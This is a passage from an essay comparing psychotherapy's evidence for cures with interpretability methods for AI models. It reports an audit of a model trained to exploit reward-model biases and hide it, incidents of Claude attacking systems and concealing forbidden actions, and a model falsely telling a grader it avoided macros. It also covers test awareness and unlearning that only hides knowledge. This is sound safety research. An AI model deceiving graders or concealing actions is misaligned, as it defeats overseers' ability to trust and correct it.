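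The audit cases have no comparison group, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran an experiment with one. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had given a hidden motive. Its training data included invented documents about a study of 52 supposed biases in reward models, the models that grade an AI's answers during training. One supposed bias was toward recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent then had to find the cause of the model's odd behaviour, using different tools in different runs.

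Agents with the new tool could find the hidden motive without access to the training data, which they could not do reliably with earlier tools. Typically, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, translated the activations, and read in the translation that adding chocolate was a known bias of reward models. The tool also helped agents that could search all the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not help agents with or without access to the data.

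But when agents could search only the first stage of the training data, which contained the invented documents, they did well with search alone, and the tool didn't improve their results. They tended to search for "reward model" and find the documents almost immediately. Agents that could search all of the data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages, where they expected to find the cause of misbehaviour.

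Orgad and colleagues ask for this kind of comparison. Here, looking inside the model helps when the investigator can't see the training data or is searching the wrong part of it, but an ordinary search is enough when the evidence is easy to find. Few people outside a model's developer can see its training data, so looking inside the model could be especially valuable to independent auditors, if the developer gives them access to the activations.

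Chen and colleagues' persona vectors can also be used to find bad training data, by measuring how far each example would push a model towards a trait. In a large collection of real conversations, the vectors identified harmful examples that a language model had missed when screening the same data. In these cases, engineers can use interpretability to find which examples to remove, and then correct the model by conventional means, as in Amodei's comparison with a doctor's scan.

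The new tool takes a lot of computation, which limits how widely engineers can use it. Training one for an open model with 27 billion weights took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. It then generates about 500 tokens for every activation it explains, so analysing every token is impractical for conversations longer than about 10,000 tokens. A linear probe takes far less computation, but it detects only what it was trained to detect.

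The tool also gives a second way to study test awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated 50 activations from each of many conversations with Opus 4.6 and looked for references to being tested. They found references in two ordinary coding sessions (4%), both about designing tests. In 10 of 16 sets of test conversations, more than 5% of the conversations contained such references, and in seven of those sets the model never mentioned a test in its answers.

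Steering against test awareness lowered this measure, which supports the method used on Sonnet 4.5. Rewriting the prompts to sound like real requests also lowered it. Measured awareness was the same or lower in all 11 sets of tests that the researchers rewrote, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance. More realistic tests are therefore a serious alternative to steering for now.

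### How the laboratories have changed their plans

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had given up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks as its main goal. They were disappointed with their own and others' progress. They now choose a problem that matters for safety, define a task to measure their progress on it, and start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes or reading the model's written reasoning. They turn to more complicated methods only if those fail.

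Their reasons come partly from having spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, which they judged by how accurately they could reconstruct activations with few features. They now think they learned little from these scores, because nobody knew how accurate a reconstruction had to be to be useful. They learned far more from trying to use the autoencoders, even though the results were mostly poor. Judging therapy by how much insight it produces has a similar problem, because a measure of understanding can improve for years without anyone checking whether the understanding helps.

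Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on fully explaining how models work, and now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, including incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions it was not allowed to take. The team is also continuing its basic research.

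Another reason is that models' written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The translation tool had already found an example in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but it used one and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. The tool's explanations described this line as a way to mislead a grader, but the model's written output did not.

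In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, 2026, OpenAI names four outside organizations that will assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. One of them is Goodfire, a startup that studies the internals of AI models. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times that summer, while staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches.

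All three companies now want interpretability mainly for investigation and monitoring, where it has worked best. The companies read the same research and respond to the same incidents, so their decisions are not independent evidence that it works. But people who spent years trying to understand models completely would have had good reason to continue if that work had been producing repairs.

### The case for seeking full understanding

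Some researchers think this change of direction is a mistake, or at least that too many people could follow it. Orgad and colleagues cite David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research because nobody can yet tell which techniques will be useful. Such research has led to useful work before. A 2021 study proposed that feed-forward networks act as memories without suggesting a particular use for the idea, and ROME followed a year later. Orgad and colleagues also say that the discovery of induction heads, parts of a model that continue patterns from earlier in the text, influenced the design of Mamba, a different type of language model.

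Nanda and colleagues don't deny that such surprises happen. They describe complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several, and can't rule out that it would succeed with more time. But they object that researchers without a practical test can easily convince themselves they are making progress. They leave room for curiosity, but recommend setting a time limit and then finding a task on which to test the results. Their target is two weeks, which they call aggressive, and they expect the best limit to vary. A two-week limit suits a team that wants results within a few years, but it would probably have ended a good deal of basic science.

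Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argues that full understanding of AI models may be closer than most of his colleagues believe. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) gives his main example, a neuron in an early image-recognition model that responds to both cars and cats. Cammarata found that it responds to a V shape that cars and cats share. Researchers had taken such neurons as a sign of hopeless complexity, but if many of them have similarly simple explanations, much of that apparent complexity could be a misreading.

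Chris Potts of Stanford University replied that the post is little more than a hunch. One reinterpreted neuron in an old image model is weak evidence about much larger language models. Even if Cammarata is right, a mechanism that is easy to understand may still be hard to change without side effects.

The strongest reason to want near-complete understanding of a model is to verify that it has no hidden faults, such as a tendency to deceive, rather than to repair known ones. An engineer can correct emergent misalignment by finding one cause, or just a training set that works, but to show that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive, she would have to rule out every mechanism that could produce one. A probe or steering vector only covers what someone thought to look for. Orgad and colleagues regard this kind of verification as largely unsolved, even for models whose weights are public. Jacob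 Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, another critic of Cammarata's post, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the leading models.

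## Does a successful correction show that the explanation was true?

When a treatment or an edit works, people often take that as evidence that the explanation behind it was right. Freud defended psychoanalysis this way, and interpretability researchers reason similarly when they change part of a model to confirm what that part does. Success is strong evidence only if the treatment or edit would probably have failed had the explanation been wrong.

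### Freud's argument from cure

Freud's critics most often objected that psychoanalysis worked by suggestion. They argued that analysts put ideas into their patients' minds, and that the patients got better because they trusted the analyst. If so, the cures were no evidence for anything analysts believed about childhood or unconscious wishes.

Freud replied in a 1917 lecture that an analyst can easily make a patient a disciple of some theory, but that this affects only the patient's intellect, not the illness. He argued that patients overcome their conflicts only if what the analyst tells them to look for "corresponds with what actually does exist in" them. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum called this the tally argument, because another translation has "tally" in place of "corresponds".

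In *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984), Grünbaum reduced it to two premises:

1. Only psychoanalysis can give patients correct insight into the unconscious causes of their neurosis.
2. No patient recovers lastingly without that insight.

If both premises were true, a lasting cure would show that the interpretations had been correct. But they also imply that neuroses never clear up on their own and that no other therapy cures them. Grünbaum objected that patients do recover without treatment or with other treatments, and that suggestion or a placebo effect could explain the cures in psychoanalysis too. The students who lost their fear of public speaking in Paul's experiment had not explored its origins, although Freud might have denied that such a narrow fear was a neurosis. A more awkward case comes from Freud's own lecture, where he recalled that hypnotic suggestion, which he thought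 merely covered problems up, had sometimes brought complete and lasting success.

Freud relied on more than cures. He expected wrong guesses to drop out as an analysis went on, and he treated early improvements with suspicion. He also noted that psychotic patients, whom he thought immune to suggestion, described the same kinds of fantasy. This last argument is the best of the three because it doesn't depend on anyone getting better, but analysts still had to decide what the fantasies meant.

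Several philosophers, including Richard Wollheim, doubt that Freud ever used the argument as Grünbaum states it. Greenwood (1996), in *Freud's ‘Tally’ Argument, Placebo Control Treatments, and the Evaluation of Psychotherapy*, reads the argument as a claim about what follows from the psychoanalytic explanation of cures, not about how well psychoanalysis works. Researchers often neglect this distinction, but a trial can show that a therapy works without showing why. Grünbaum complained in a letter to The New York Review of Books that Wollheim and Thomas Nagel had missed his main point, which was that Freud's own arguments and evidence don't support the theory of repression.

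### How much a success is worth

Grünbaum's objection is easier to apply to other cases in the form of a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(success if the explanation is true) / P(success if it is false)

A successful correction multiplies the odds that the explanation is true by the chance of success if it is true, divided by the chance of success if it is false. A therapist might give her explanation a 50% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 1, and expect the treatment to work 80% of the time if it is right. How much she learns from a success then depends on how often the treatment would work if she were wrong.

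| Chance of success if the explanation is false | Likelihood ratio of a success | Chance it is true after a success | Chance it is true after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 89% | 18% |
| 40% | 2 | 67% | 25% |
| 60% | 1.3 | 57% | 33% |
| 80% | 1 | 50% | 50% |

If Freud's second premise is true, the chance of a cure when the explanation is false (the first column) is zero, so a single cure would prove the explanation. Grünbaum argued that this chance is substantial. If it is 60%, the therapist learns very little from a success and more from a failure.

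Therapists and engineers both need a control to find out how often a correction works without the true explanation, because they can't tell this from successes alone.

### Wrong explanations that help

A wrong explanation may even help because it is slightly wrong. The British psychoanalyst Edward Glover came to this idea in *The Therapeutic Effect of Inexact Interpretation* (1931). Analysts had recently discovered new kinds of unconscious fantasy. If these caused patients' neuroses, earlier analysts could not have interpreted those fantasies correctly, yet these analysts had reported cures. Glover asked what had cured their patients.

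One of Glover's answers starts from the idea that a phobia is an inexact explanation of anxiety. A boy who is frightened of his own anger at his father may come to fear dogs instead, which is more bearable because he can avoid dogs. A therapist's inexact interpretation can be a better substitute than the phobia. The patient can accept it because it is close to the truth, yet it still spares him the real source of the anxiety. Glover thought that a flagrantly wrong interpretation would probably do nothing unless the analyst had great authority over the patient. He thought a slightly wrong one could relieve symptoms but make deeper analysis harder.

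Glover suggested that analysts could check whether a wrong explanation can bring relief by pretending to agree when a patient offers one of his own. He predicted that in nine cases out of ten the patient would feel relieved and lose interest. He gave no data, and patients might lose interest because people often drop a subject once someone agrees with them. But if Glover is right, relief is a particularly bad guide to whether an interpretation is true or only close to the truth. Therapists need to make that distinction because they seldom offer patients wildly implausible explanations.

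The philosopher David Jopling makes a broader claim in *Placebo insight* (2001), where he calls it implausible that insights have to be true to help. Therapists who aim at insight commonly hold that true insights fit the facts "like a key fits a lock", as he describes their view in *Much ado to know myself* (2011). His book *Talking Cures and Placebo Effects* defends the hypothesis that changes in psychodynamic therapy are sometimes due to placebos.

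The man who panicked in lifts shows how this could happen. Suppose his therapist tells him that he panics because he was shut in a cupboard as a small child. This never happened and he has no memory of it, but the story makes sense to him. He stops thinking that he is going mad, expects to get better and tries the lift again. The explanation felt true and helped him, but neither fact is evidence that he was ever shut in a cupboard.

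Jopling argues only that this happens sometimes. To find out how often, researchers would have to compare true and false insights, but usually nobody knows which are which.

### Do accurate interpretations work better?

Researchers can come closer to that comparison by rating how accurate interpretations are. Crits-Christoph, Cooper and Luborsky did this with 43 patients in psychodynamic therapy in *The Accuracy of Therapists' Interpretations and the Outcome of Dynamic Psychotherapy* (1988). Judges identified each patient's main relationship pattern from what the patient said about other people. The pattern consisted of what the patient wanted, how others responded and how the patient then reacted. The researchers then measured how well the therapist's interpretations in two early sessions matched this pattern.

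Patients improved more when their therapists' interpretations accurately described their wishes and other people's responses. The link was moderately strong and remained after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the therapeutic alliance and for general errors in technique. Accuracy about the patient's own reactions was not related to outcome.

This is the best evidence for Freud's view, because it suggests that the content of an interpretation matters as well as the therapist's confidence in it. But the researchers compared the interpretations with a summary of the patients' own stories, not with the causes of their symptoms. "You long for closeness and expect to be turned away" can accurately describe a woman's relationships even if her depression has another cause. Therapists may also find it easier to interpret accurately when patients have clear, simple patterns, and those patients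 might have done well anyway.

Later studies make it harder to attribute patients' improvement to the truth of the interpretation itself. Crits-Christoph, Barber and Kurcias reported in 1993 that accurate early interpretations were associated with a better alliance later in treatment, so patients may have benefited from feeling understood. In 2010, Crits-Christoph, Connolly Gibbons and colleagues studied 72 depressed patients and found that more accurate interpretations of relationship patterns were associated with better outcomes in interpersonal therapy, which focuses on relationships, but worse outcomes in cognitive therapy. If hearing the truth about one's relationships were healing in itself, it should have helped in both treatments. Perhaps it helps only when the rest of the therapy uses it, and otherwise takes up time.

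There is little other research to settle the matter, because most studies have only counted interpretations.

### Editing a model in random places

Engineers have an advantage here because they can deliberately apply a correction in the wrong place. Many researchers locate a behaviour in some part of a model, edit that part, and treat a change in the behaviour as confirmation of the location. Hase and colleagues warned that such an experiment does not show whether the edit had to be made there or would have worked better elsewhere. Wang and Veitch later tested how strong this evidence is in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025).

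The researchers used Alpaca-7B, a small language model, and 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The model's attention consists of 1,024 units called heads. Following an earlier method, they trained a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones, and chose the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. They then steered the model by adding, at those heads, the difference between the average activations for true and false answers.

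This made the model's answers more truthful. Wang and Veitch repeated the procedure with 16 random sets of 16 heads, which did far worse (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸) and often had no noticeable effect. Most researchers would have stopped testing at this point and concluded that the chosen heads are where the model represents truth.

But the comparison was biased against the random heads. The researchers had calculated each steering vector from the same activations they used to choose the heads. Where a probe could barely separate true from false, the steering vector was mostly noise, so steering may have failed even if the head was a good place to intervene.

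Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best possible edit at each location. They trained a small adjustment to make true answers more likely and false ones less likely, allowing it to act only through the selected heads. The adjustment worked about as well at the 16 heads chosen by the probes as fine-tuning with no restriction on location, and it often worked just as well at random heads.

They then tried editing one head at a time. Of 24 heads chosen at random, five were each enough to match unrestricted fine-tuning, although none had an accurate probe. Suppose an engineer claims that one particular head controls truthfulness, and the best edit there works perfectly. Even if her theory guaranteed this result, it would also occur at about 5 in 24 random heads, so the likelihood ratio is at most roughly 4.8. If she started at 50% confidence, she should now be at most about 83% confident.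 With 16 heads, the ratio is much closer to 1.

The 16 heads may still matter for how the unedited model handles truth, and they did have a slight advantage when the model chose between fixed answers. The trained edit may be too powerful to test this, because it can add information that a head never carried, just as a therapist can teach a patient something new without uncovering anything. But if the edit can do that, its success is not evidence for the localization.

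If several unrelated attention heads can each make a model more or less truthful, an engineer can't monitor its truthfulness by watching only the heads she found with probes. Wang and Veitch studied only one behaviour in one small model, so other behaviours may be easier to localize.

### Corrections that create their own pathway

An edit can also work by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that returns its input. It has three hidden units. Units 1 and 3 copy the input, and unit 2 is always zero. The output is unit 3 plus twice unit 2, so unit 1 has no effect on it.

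Researchers who don't know this might look for the input by patching, which means running the network on one input while copying part of its activations from a run on another. If they copy unit 3 from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, the output changes from 1 to 5, as it should. But copying the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally gives the same result.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
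|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with the direction (1, 1, 0) copied from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The two runs differ by 4 in unit 1. Because the researchers patch along a direction that includes units 1 and 2, half of that difference goes into each. Unit 1 rises from 1 to 3, which doesn't affect the output. Unit 2, which is normally dormant, rises from 0 to 2 and adds 4 to the output. Anyone who judged by the output would conclude that the network uses this direction to carry the input, although it normally uses unit 3.

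Makelov and colleagues concede that in such a simple network the distinction is partly a matter of description, because choosing different axes would swap the directions' roles. They argue that this is much less plausible in a real model, where the alternative routes run through different components.

They found a real case in GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers. Given "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model continues with "Mary", partly by keeping track of which name came first. They used an automatic search to find a direction in one feed-forward network that seemed to carry this information. They then copied the model's activity along that direction from a sentence with the names in the other order, and measured how far its preference for "Mary" over "John" fell, with 100% meaning that no preference remained.

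| What they copied | Fall in the preference for the right name |
|---|---|
| The direction found in the feed-forward network | 46.7% |
| The part of that direction that can affect the output | 13.5% |
| The feed-forward network's whole activation | −8% |
| A direction found in the running vector | 140.7% |
| The whole running vector | 123.6% |

A fall of 46.7% is large for a single direction in a single component, even though it rarely changed the model's actual answer. But if the feed-forward network carried the order of the names, copying its whole activation should also have weakened the right answer, and doing so slightly strengthened it. In the running vector, copying the single direction and copying the whole activation had similar effects, and Makelov and colleagues use further experiments to argue that the model does represent the order of the names there. Patching can therefore find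 the right mechanism, but a changed output isn't enough to show that it has.

The same illusion may explain why ROME can insert a fact at layers where tracing doesn't find it. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME-style edit of the weights. Such an edit can therefore activate a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact.

### Random features and unreliable labels

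Sparse autoencoders need random baselines for a similar reason. Researchers have judged these autoencoders by how well they reconstruct activations, how easily people or models can label their features, and how precisely the features can be used to edit a model's answers. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether good scores mean that an autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses.

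The first test used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well even when most of the features it has learned are wrong.

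Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so for Gemma 2 the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with ones whose training was restricted. In one version, they fixed the dictionary's directions at random and trained only the rest. In a milder version, each direction could change but had to stay close to its random starting point. The milder version nearly matched full training on how well another model could predict a feature's activity from its label (0.88 against 0.90). It did as well or better at editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about the language people speak there.

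The tie in editing is less damaging than it sounds, because the milder version is not very random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which still allows

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random direction and u is any direction at right angles to it that training finds useful. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 leaves plenty of room for learning.

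The fully random dictionary is the better control. It scored 0.57 to 0.62 at editing, while the trained dictionaries scored 0.72 to 0.74. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. Relative to that baseline, random directions achieved roughly a third to a half of the improvement that trained ones did. Trained features do contribute something, but a successful edit is weaker evidence for them than it appears without the random comparison. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a case for abandoning them.

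A real feature can also have the wrong label. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined publicly available features for Llama 3.1. One feature labelled "references to coffee" also responded to "coffin" and seemed to represent the letters "coff". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote words such as "casket" instead of "coffin".

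Some researchers, including a team at Anthropic, have used steering to check such labels, but whether this works depends on the test. If an engineer suppressed the feature in texts about breakfast, they would expect fewer mentions of coffee whether the feature represented the drink or the letters, so the likelihood ratio would be about 1. The funeral sentence is a far more informative test because the two explanations predict different results.

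Ronge and colleagues found other misleading labels. A feature labelled as exposure to hazards also responded to exposure in photography, and one labelled as climate change was active on more than 96% of tokens. They also found features that matched their labels, both in what activated them and in how they changed the model's output. They chose their examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common misleading labels are.

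### Choosing the right control

These cases need two kinds of control, one for each way a correction could succeed even if the explanation were false. Almost any intervention might have worked, or a different explanation might have led to the same result.

| What the control tests | With patients | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Would almost anything have worked? | An equally credible treatment without the explanation | Random directions or locations, with edits optimized just as carefully |
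| Would a wrong explanation have worked? | A plan based on another patient's problem | A rival explanation, on inputs where the two predict different results |

The medical triage study used random concepts to answer the first question, and Schulte's trial used other patients' plans to answer the second. An explanation can pass one test and fail the other. For example, the "coff" feature would easily outperform a random direction at suppressing the word "coffee", even though its label is wrong.

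Random controls are easy to run on models. An engineer can compare her edit with a thousand random ones and see where it ranks. But as Wang and Veitch's first comparison shows, the control has to be as well designed as her edit and differ only in not being based on the explanation.

Studies of therapy must meet the same requirement, but researchers have fewer ways to do so. A false interpretation delivered without conviction is too weak a control, like a placebo that patients don't believe in. Deliberately misleading patients about their lives would also be unethical. Researchers could instead randomly assign patients to therapists who sincerely hold different theories, and have judges rate beforehand which explanation fits each patient better. If patients did equally well with the worse-fitting explanation, their recovery would not be evidence that the better-fitting one was true.

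## Does a problem that was corrected without being understood come back?

Therapists and engineers can often correct a problem without knowing what caused it. Psychoanalysts have long predicted that such corrections won't last, because the cause remains and will eventually produce the old symptom or a new one. If they are right, a trial that measures symptoms soon after treatment makes therapies that don't aim at insight look better than they are. Engineers who test a model right after a repair could overestimate the repair for the same reason.

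### The prediction of symptom substitution

In psychoanalytic theory, a symptom is a compromise between a repressed wish and the patient's defence against it. On this view, a boy might fear dogs because he can't bear his anger at his father. A behaviour therapist could teach him to stroke dogs without mentioning his father. The boy would still be angry, so the theory predicts that he will develop another symptom to keep the anger out of mind, perhaps a fear of horses or a washing ritual. Psychologists call this symptom substitution. According to Jacobi's *Symptomverschiebung in der Verhaltenstherapie* ("Symptom substitution in behaviour therapy", 1999), the term goes back to the days of hypnotherapy.

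Behaviour therapists don't expect new symptoms, since they regard the fear as a learned habit with no hidden purpose. Grünbaum therefore counted symptom substitution as a risky prediction, one that could easily turn out false and that rival theories don't share. New symptoms after successful behaviour therapy would be much better evidence for psychoanalysis than cures are.

Researchers never tested the prediction of symptom substitution thoroughly enough. Tryon (2008), in *Whatever happened to symptom substitution?*, wrote that psychologists had "abandoned rather than answered" the question, partly because substitution did not seem to occur and partly because they thought it too hard to study. Psyciencia's *¿Qué sucede cuando un síntoma deja de estar presente*, a Spanish-language account of Tryon's review, describes the studies that looked for substitution, including a 1973 review by Nurnberger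 and Hingtgen of behavioural treatment for phobias, bedwetting, stuttering and tics, which found hardly any cases.

The patients most like Breuer and Freud's were ten people Speed treated in the 1990s. A psychological problem kept them from walking normally. After behaviour therapy, all ten walked normally. An average of 20 months later, two were using a wheelchair again some of the time, but none had developed a different disorder. With only ten patients, the true rate of such substitution could still be as high as one in four.

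Tryon found only two published claims of substitution. In one case, therapists treated a four-year-old boy for sucking his thumb. He had not been wetting his bed, but within two weeks he was doing so every night. When they stopped the treatment, the bedwetting became less frequent and the thumb-sucking returned. Tryon objected that thumb-sucking is normal at that age and that the stress of an unwise treatment could explain the bedwetting. The objection is plausible, but either side can easily dismiss a case this way, by disputing whether the original problem was a symptom at all.

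### Why substitution is hard to test

Psyciencia lists several difficulties that Kazdin raised. A patient who recovers from panic attacks and becomes depressed a year later, after a death in the family, may have a new, unrelated problem. A couple's quarrels may have been there all along and become noticeable only once the panic stopped. The theory also doesn't specify when a new symptom should appear, so its defenders can always say that it hasn't appeared yet.

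Ordinary treatment trials provide little evidence on this question, because researchers who treat a phobia usually ask afterwards about the phobia and not about eating or sleep. Thousands of behavioural studies had not tested for symptom substitution, so Tryon refused to count them as evidence against it.

A comparison group solves part of the problem by showing how many new symptoms appear anyway. Peterson, McGuire and colleagues used one in *An Empirical Examination of Symptom Substitution Associated with Behavior Therapy* (2016), a study of people with Tourette's disorder or similar conditions, which cause involuntary movements and sounds called tics. Tics are easy to observe and count. The researchers combined two trials that had randomly assigned patients to ten weeks of behaviour therapy or supportive therapy. Patients in behaviour therapy learned to make a tic impossible by tensing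 certain muscles. Those in supportive therapy received information and encouragement but no advice on controlling tics.

| | Behaviour therapy | Supportive therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 116 | 112 |
| Much or very much improved | 45% | 13% |
| Developed a new bothersome tic | 62% | 55% |
| Average number of new tics | 1.25 | 1.26 |

Behaviour therapy helped far more patients, but the average number of new tics was almost identical, and the difference between 62% and 55% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). There was also no sign of substitution in side effects or medication changes. Among the children, anxiety, depression and other problems improved about equally in both groups.

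Patients who lost a tic during the ten weeks developed 1.44 new ones on average, compared with 0.52 for the others. This looks like substitution, but it appeared in the two groups combined, and among patients in behaviour therapy, losing a treated tic did not make a new one more likely. Peterson and colleagues attribute the pattern to the natural course of the disorder, in which tics come and go. Patients with many changeable tics have more chances both to lose one and to gain one. A clinician who saw only the patients in behaviour therapy might well have concluded that the treatment was moving tics from one part of the body to another.

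A bulimia trial by Poulsen and colleagues compared CBT directly with psychoanalytic therapy. Peterson and colleagues report that CBT did better at two years, with no evidence of symptom substitution. Psychoanalysts would find this result harder to dismiss than the tic evidence, where they could reply that ten weeks is too short or that tics are a neurological problem and so a poor test.

Replacement seems to be common after treatment for addiction. *Substitute Behaviors following Residential Substance Use Treatment in the Western Cape*, a South African study, followed 137 people admitted for treatment. At follow-up, 36% had replaced their main drug with another substance or behaviour, 23% had relapsed and 40% were abstinent. The study had no comparison group. Participants said they chose substitutes consciously, for enjoyment, to pass the time or to be with other people. A man who drank for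 company may take up gambling for the same reason, and a therapist who knows this can help him find friends elsewhere. To do so, the therapist needs to understand what the drinking does for him now, which may have little to do with how it began.

### Why fear returns after exposure

The better-known risk after exposure therapy is that the same fear comes back. A woman who has learned to stand calmly in one supermarket queue may panic in another, or in the same one six months later. Psychologists call this "return of fear" and understand it fairly well from animal experiments.

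A rat that repeatedly hears a tone before a shock will soon freeze at the tone alone. If experimenters then move the rat to a different cage and play the tone many times without a shock, it stops freezing. But it freezes at the tone again when they put it back in the first cage. Its fear can also return after a long enough delay, or after a shock that comes without the tone. So the harmless tones did not erase what the rat learned first. The psychologist Mark Bouton argued that the rat also learns that the tone can be safe, and that this new learning depends more on time and place than the original fear does.

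A simple formula, with invented numbers, shows what this means for the woman in the supermarket:

fear = D − kS

Here D is what she has learned about danger, S is what she has learned about safety from exposure, and k, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the situation brings that safety learning to mind. Let D be 8 and S be 7.

| Situation | k | Fear |
|---|---|---|
| The supermarket where she practised, with her therapist nearby | 1 | 1 |
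| A different supermarket, alone | 0.4 | 5.2 |
| A different supermarket, after practising in many places | 0.8 | 2.4 |

If exposure had erased the old learning, D itself would have fallen and she would be calm everywhere.

Michelle Craske and her colleagues applied this theory to exposure therapy. In 2002 they treated people who were afraid of spiders and found that, a week later, more fear returned in those tested in a new setting. In a later experiment, less fear returned in people who first recalled the treatment setting. Craske recommends practising in varied places, giving up comforts such as a water bottle or a companion, and designing each exercise to contradict what the patient expects to happen. Many therapists had aimed to keep the patient in the situation until the fear subsided, but the theory treats that drop in fear as a poor guide to what the patient will remember later.

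This is one of the clearest cases of research on a mechanism improving a treatment that already worked. The explanation is better supported than the individual recommendations, since trials of the separate techniques have had mixed results. The useful knowledge is again general, so a therapist can apply it without knowing why this woman became afraid.

### Whether gains from insight therapy last longer

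Psychodynamic therapists often accept that their treatment does no better than others at first, but argue that its benefits last longer. *The Neurobiological Underpinnings of Psychoanalytic Theory and Therapy* makes this case, citing evidence that patients go on improving after psychoanalytic treatment ends. In one meta-analysis it cites, the effect on general symptoms grew from 0.97 to 1.51 standard deviations. But patients in other therapies may also go on improving, so we need to know whether the gap between the therapies changes.

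Kivlighan and colleagues (2015), in *The enduring effects of psychodynamic treatments vis-à-vis alternative treatments*, tested exactly that. Their approach amounts to fitting a line,

d(t) = d₀ + bt

where d₀ is the difference between the therapies when treatment ends, t is the time since then, and b is how fast the difference changes. If insight continues to work after treatment, b should be positive, and this is what they predicted.

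Kivlighan and colleagues found that psychodynamic therapy did not gain on other treatments after therapy ended, as Flückiger, Willutzki and colleagues (2024) report in *Psychotherapy Works*. Across 25 comparisons, the estimated change in the difference between treatments was zero (b = 0.00) for the problem under treatment, for other problems and for personality. The result for personality is the strongest evidence against a lasting advantage, because psychodynamic therapists would most expect slow, lasting change there. Flückiger and colleagues emphasize what all therapies have in common, so the result fits their view, but Kivlighan and colleagues had expected the opposite. Later meta-analyses of other pairs of treatments, such as cognitive and behavioural ones, also found that differences hardly changed after treatment.

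Steinert, Munder and colleagues (2017), in *Psychodynamic Therapy*, tested whether the overall results showed the treatments to be equivalent, which is more demanding than failing to find a difference. Their research team included supporters of both psychodynamic therapy and CBT, to limit bias toward either. *The Neurobiological Underpinnings* accepts their conclusion that the treatments are equally effective.

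These averages are evidence against the claim that only insight makes recovery last. They don't show that understanding has no effect on relapse, because the other therapies involve some understanding too. A patient in CBT who knows what keeps her panic going may recognize the first signs of panic returning and go back to the supermarket before she starts avoiding it.

### Knowledge that unlearning leaves behind

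Engineers face a similar problem when they try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. After unlearning, a model may answer questions about chemical weapons as badly as if it had never read about them, yet still have the knowledge. In November 2026, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme reported that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide knowledge rather than remove it.

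One general way to distinguish the two is to measure how easily the knowledge comes back. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus did this with his own memory in 1885. He found that lists of syllables he could no longer recite took less time to learn again than they had the first time, so he must have retained something. The same measure works for a model:

savings = 1 − r/n

where r is the training an unlearned model needs to regain the knowledge, and n is what a similar model that never had it would need. If r is 100 examples and n is 1,000, the savings are 90%, and the unlearning has removed very little. The comparison model matters, since any model that knows a lot of chemistry will learn more chemistry quickly.

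The LessWrong post *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* explains why a model often needs much less training to relearn a behaviour than it needed to learn it the first time. Most unlearning methods change the weights only slightly, so they suppress the behaviour but leave the structure behind it in place. A little further training can then reconnect that structure to the model's answers. This resembles Bouton's account of fear, in which new learning suppresses the old without erasing it.

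The title of the post refers to distillation, training a new model to imitate the answers of an existing one. If those answers never contain the hidden knowledge, the new model can't learn it from them. This can turn suppression into something closer to removal without anyone having to find where the knowledge was. But it requires much more computation than an ordinary edit.

Understanding where a model keeps unwanted knowledge may make lasting removal possible with less computation. The edits that Guo and colleagues made to the networks that look facts up were harder to undo than edits guided by causal tracing. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) chose the location in advance. While training a model on Wikipedia, they directed what it learned from biology articles into a reserved set of weights, which they could then delete. Restoring the knowledge took about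 seven times as much retraining as it did after a common unlearning method. Like the memory that Garcia and colleagues designed, this method doesn't help with a model already trained in the usual way.

### Models that compensate for a correction

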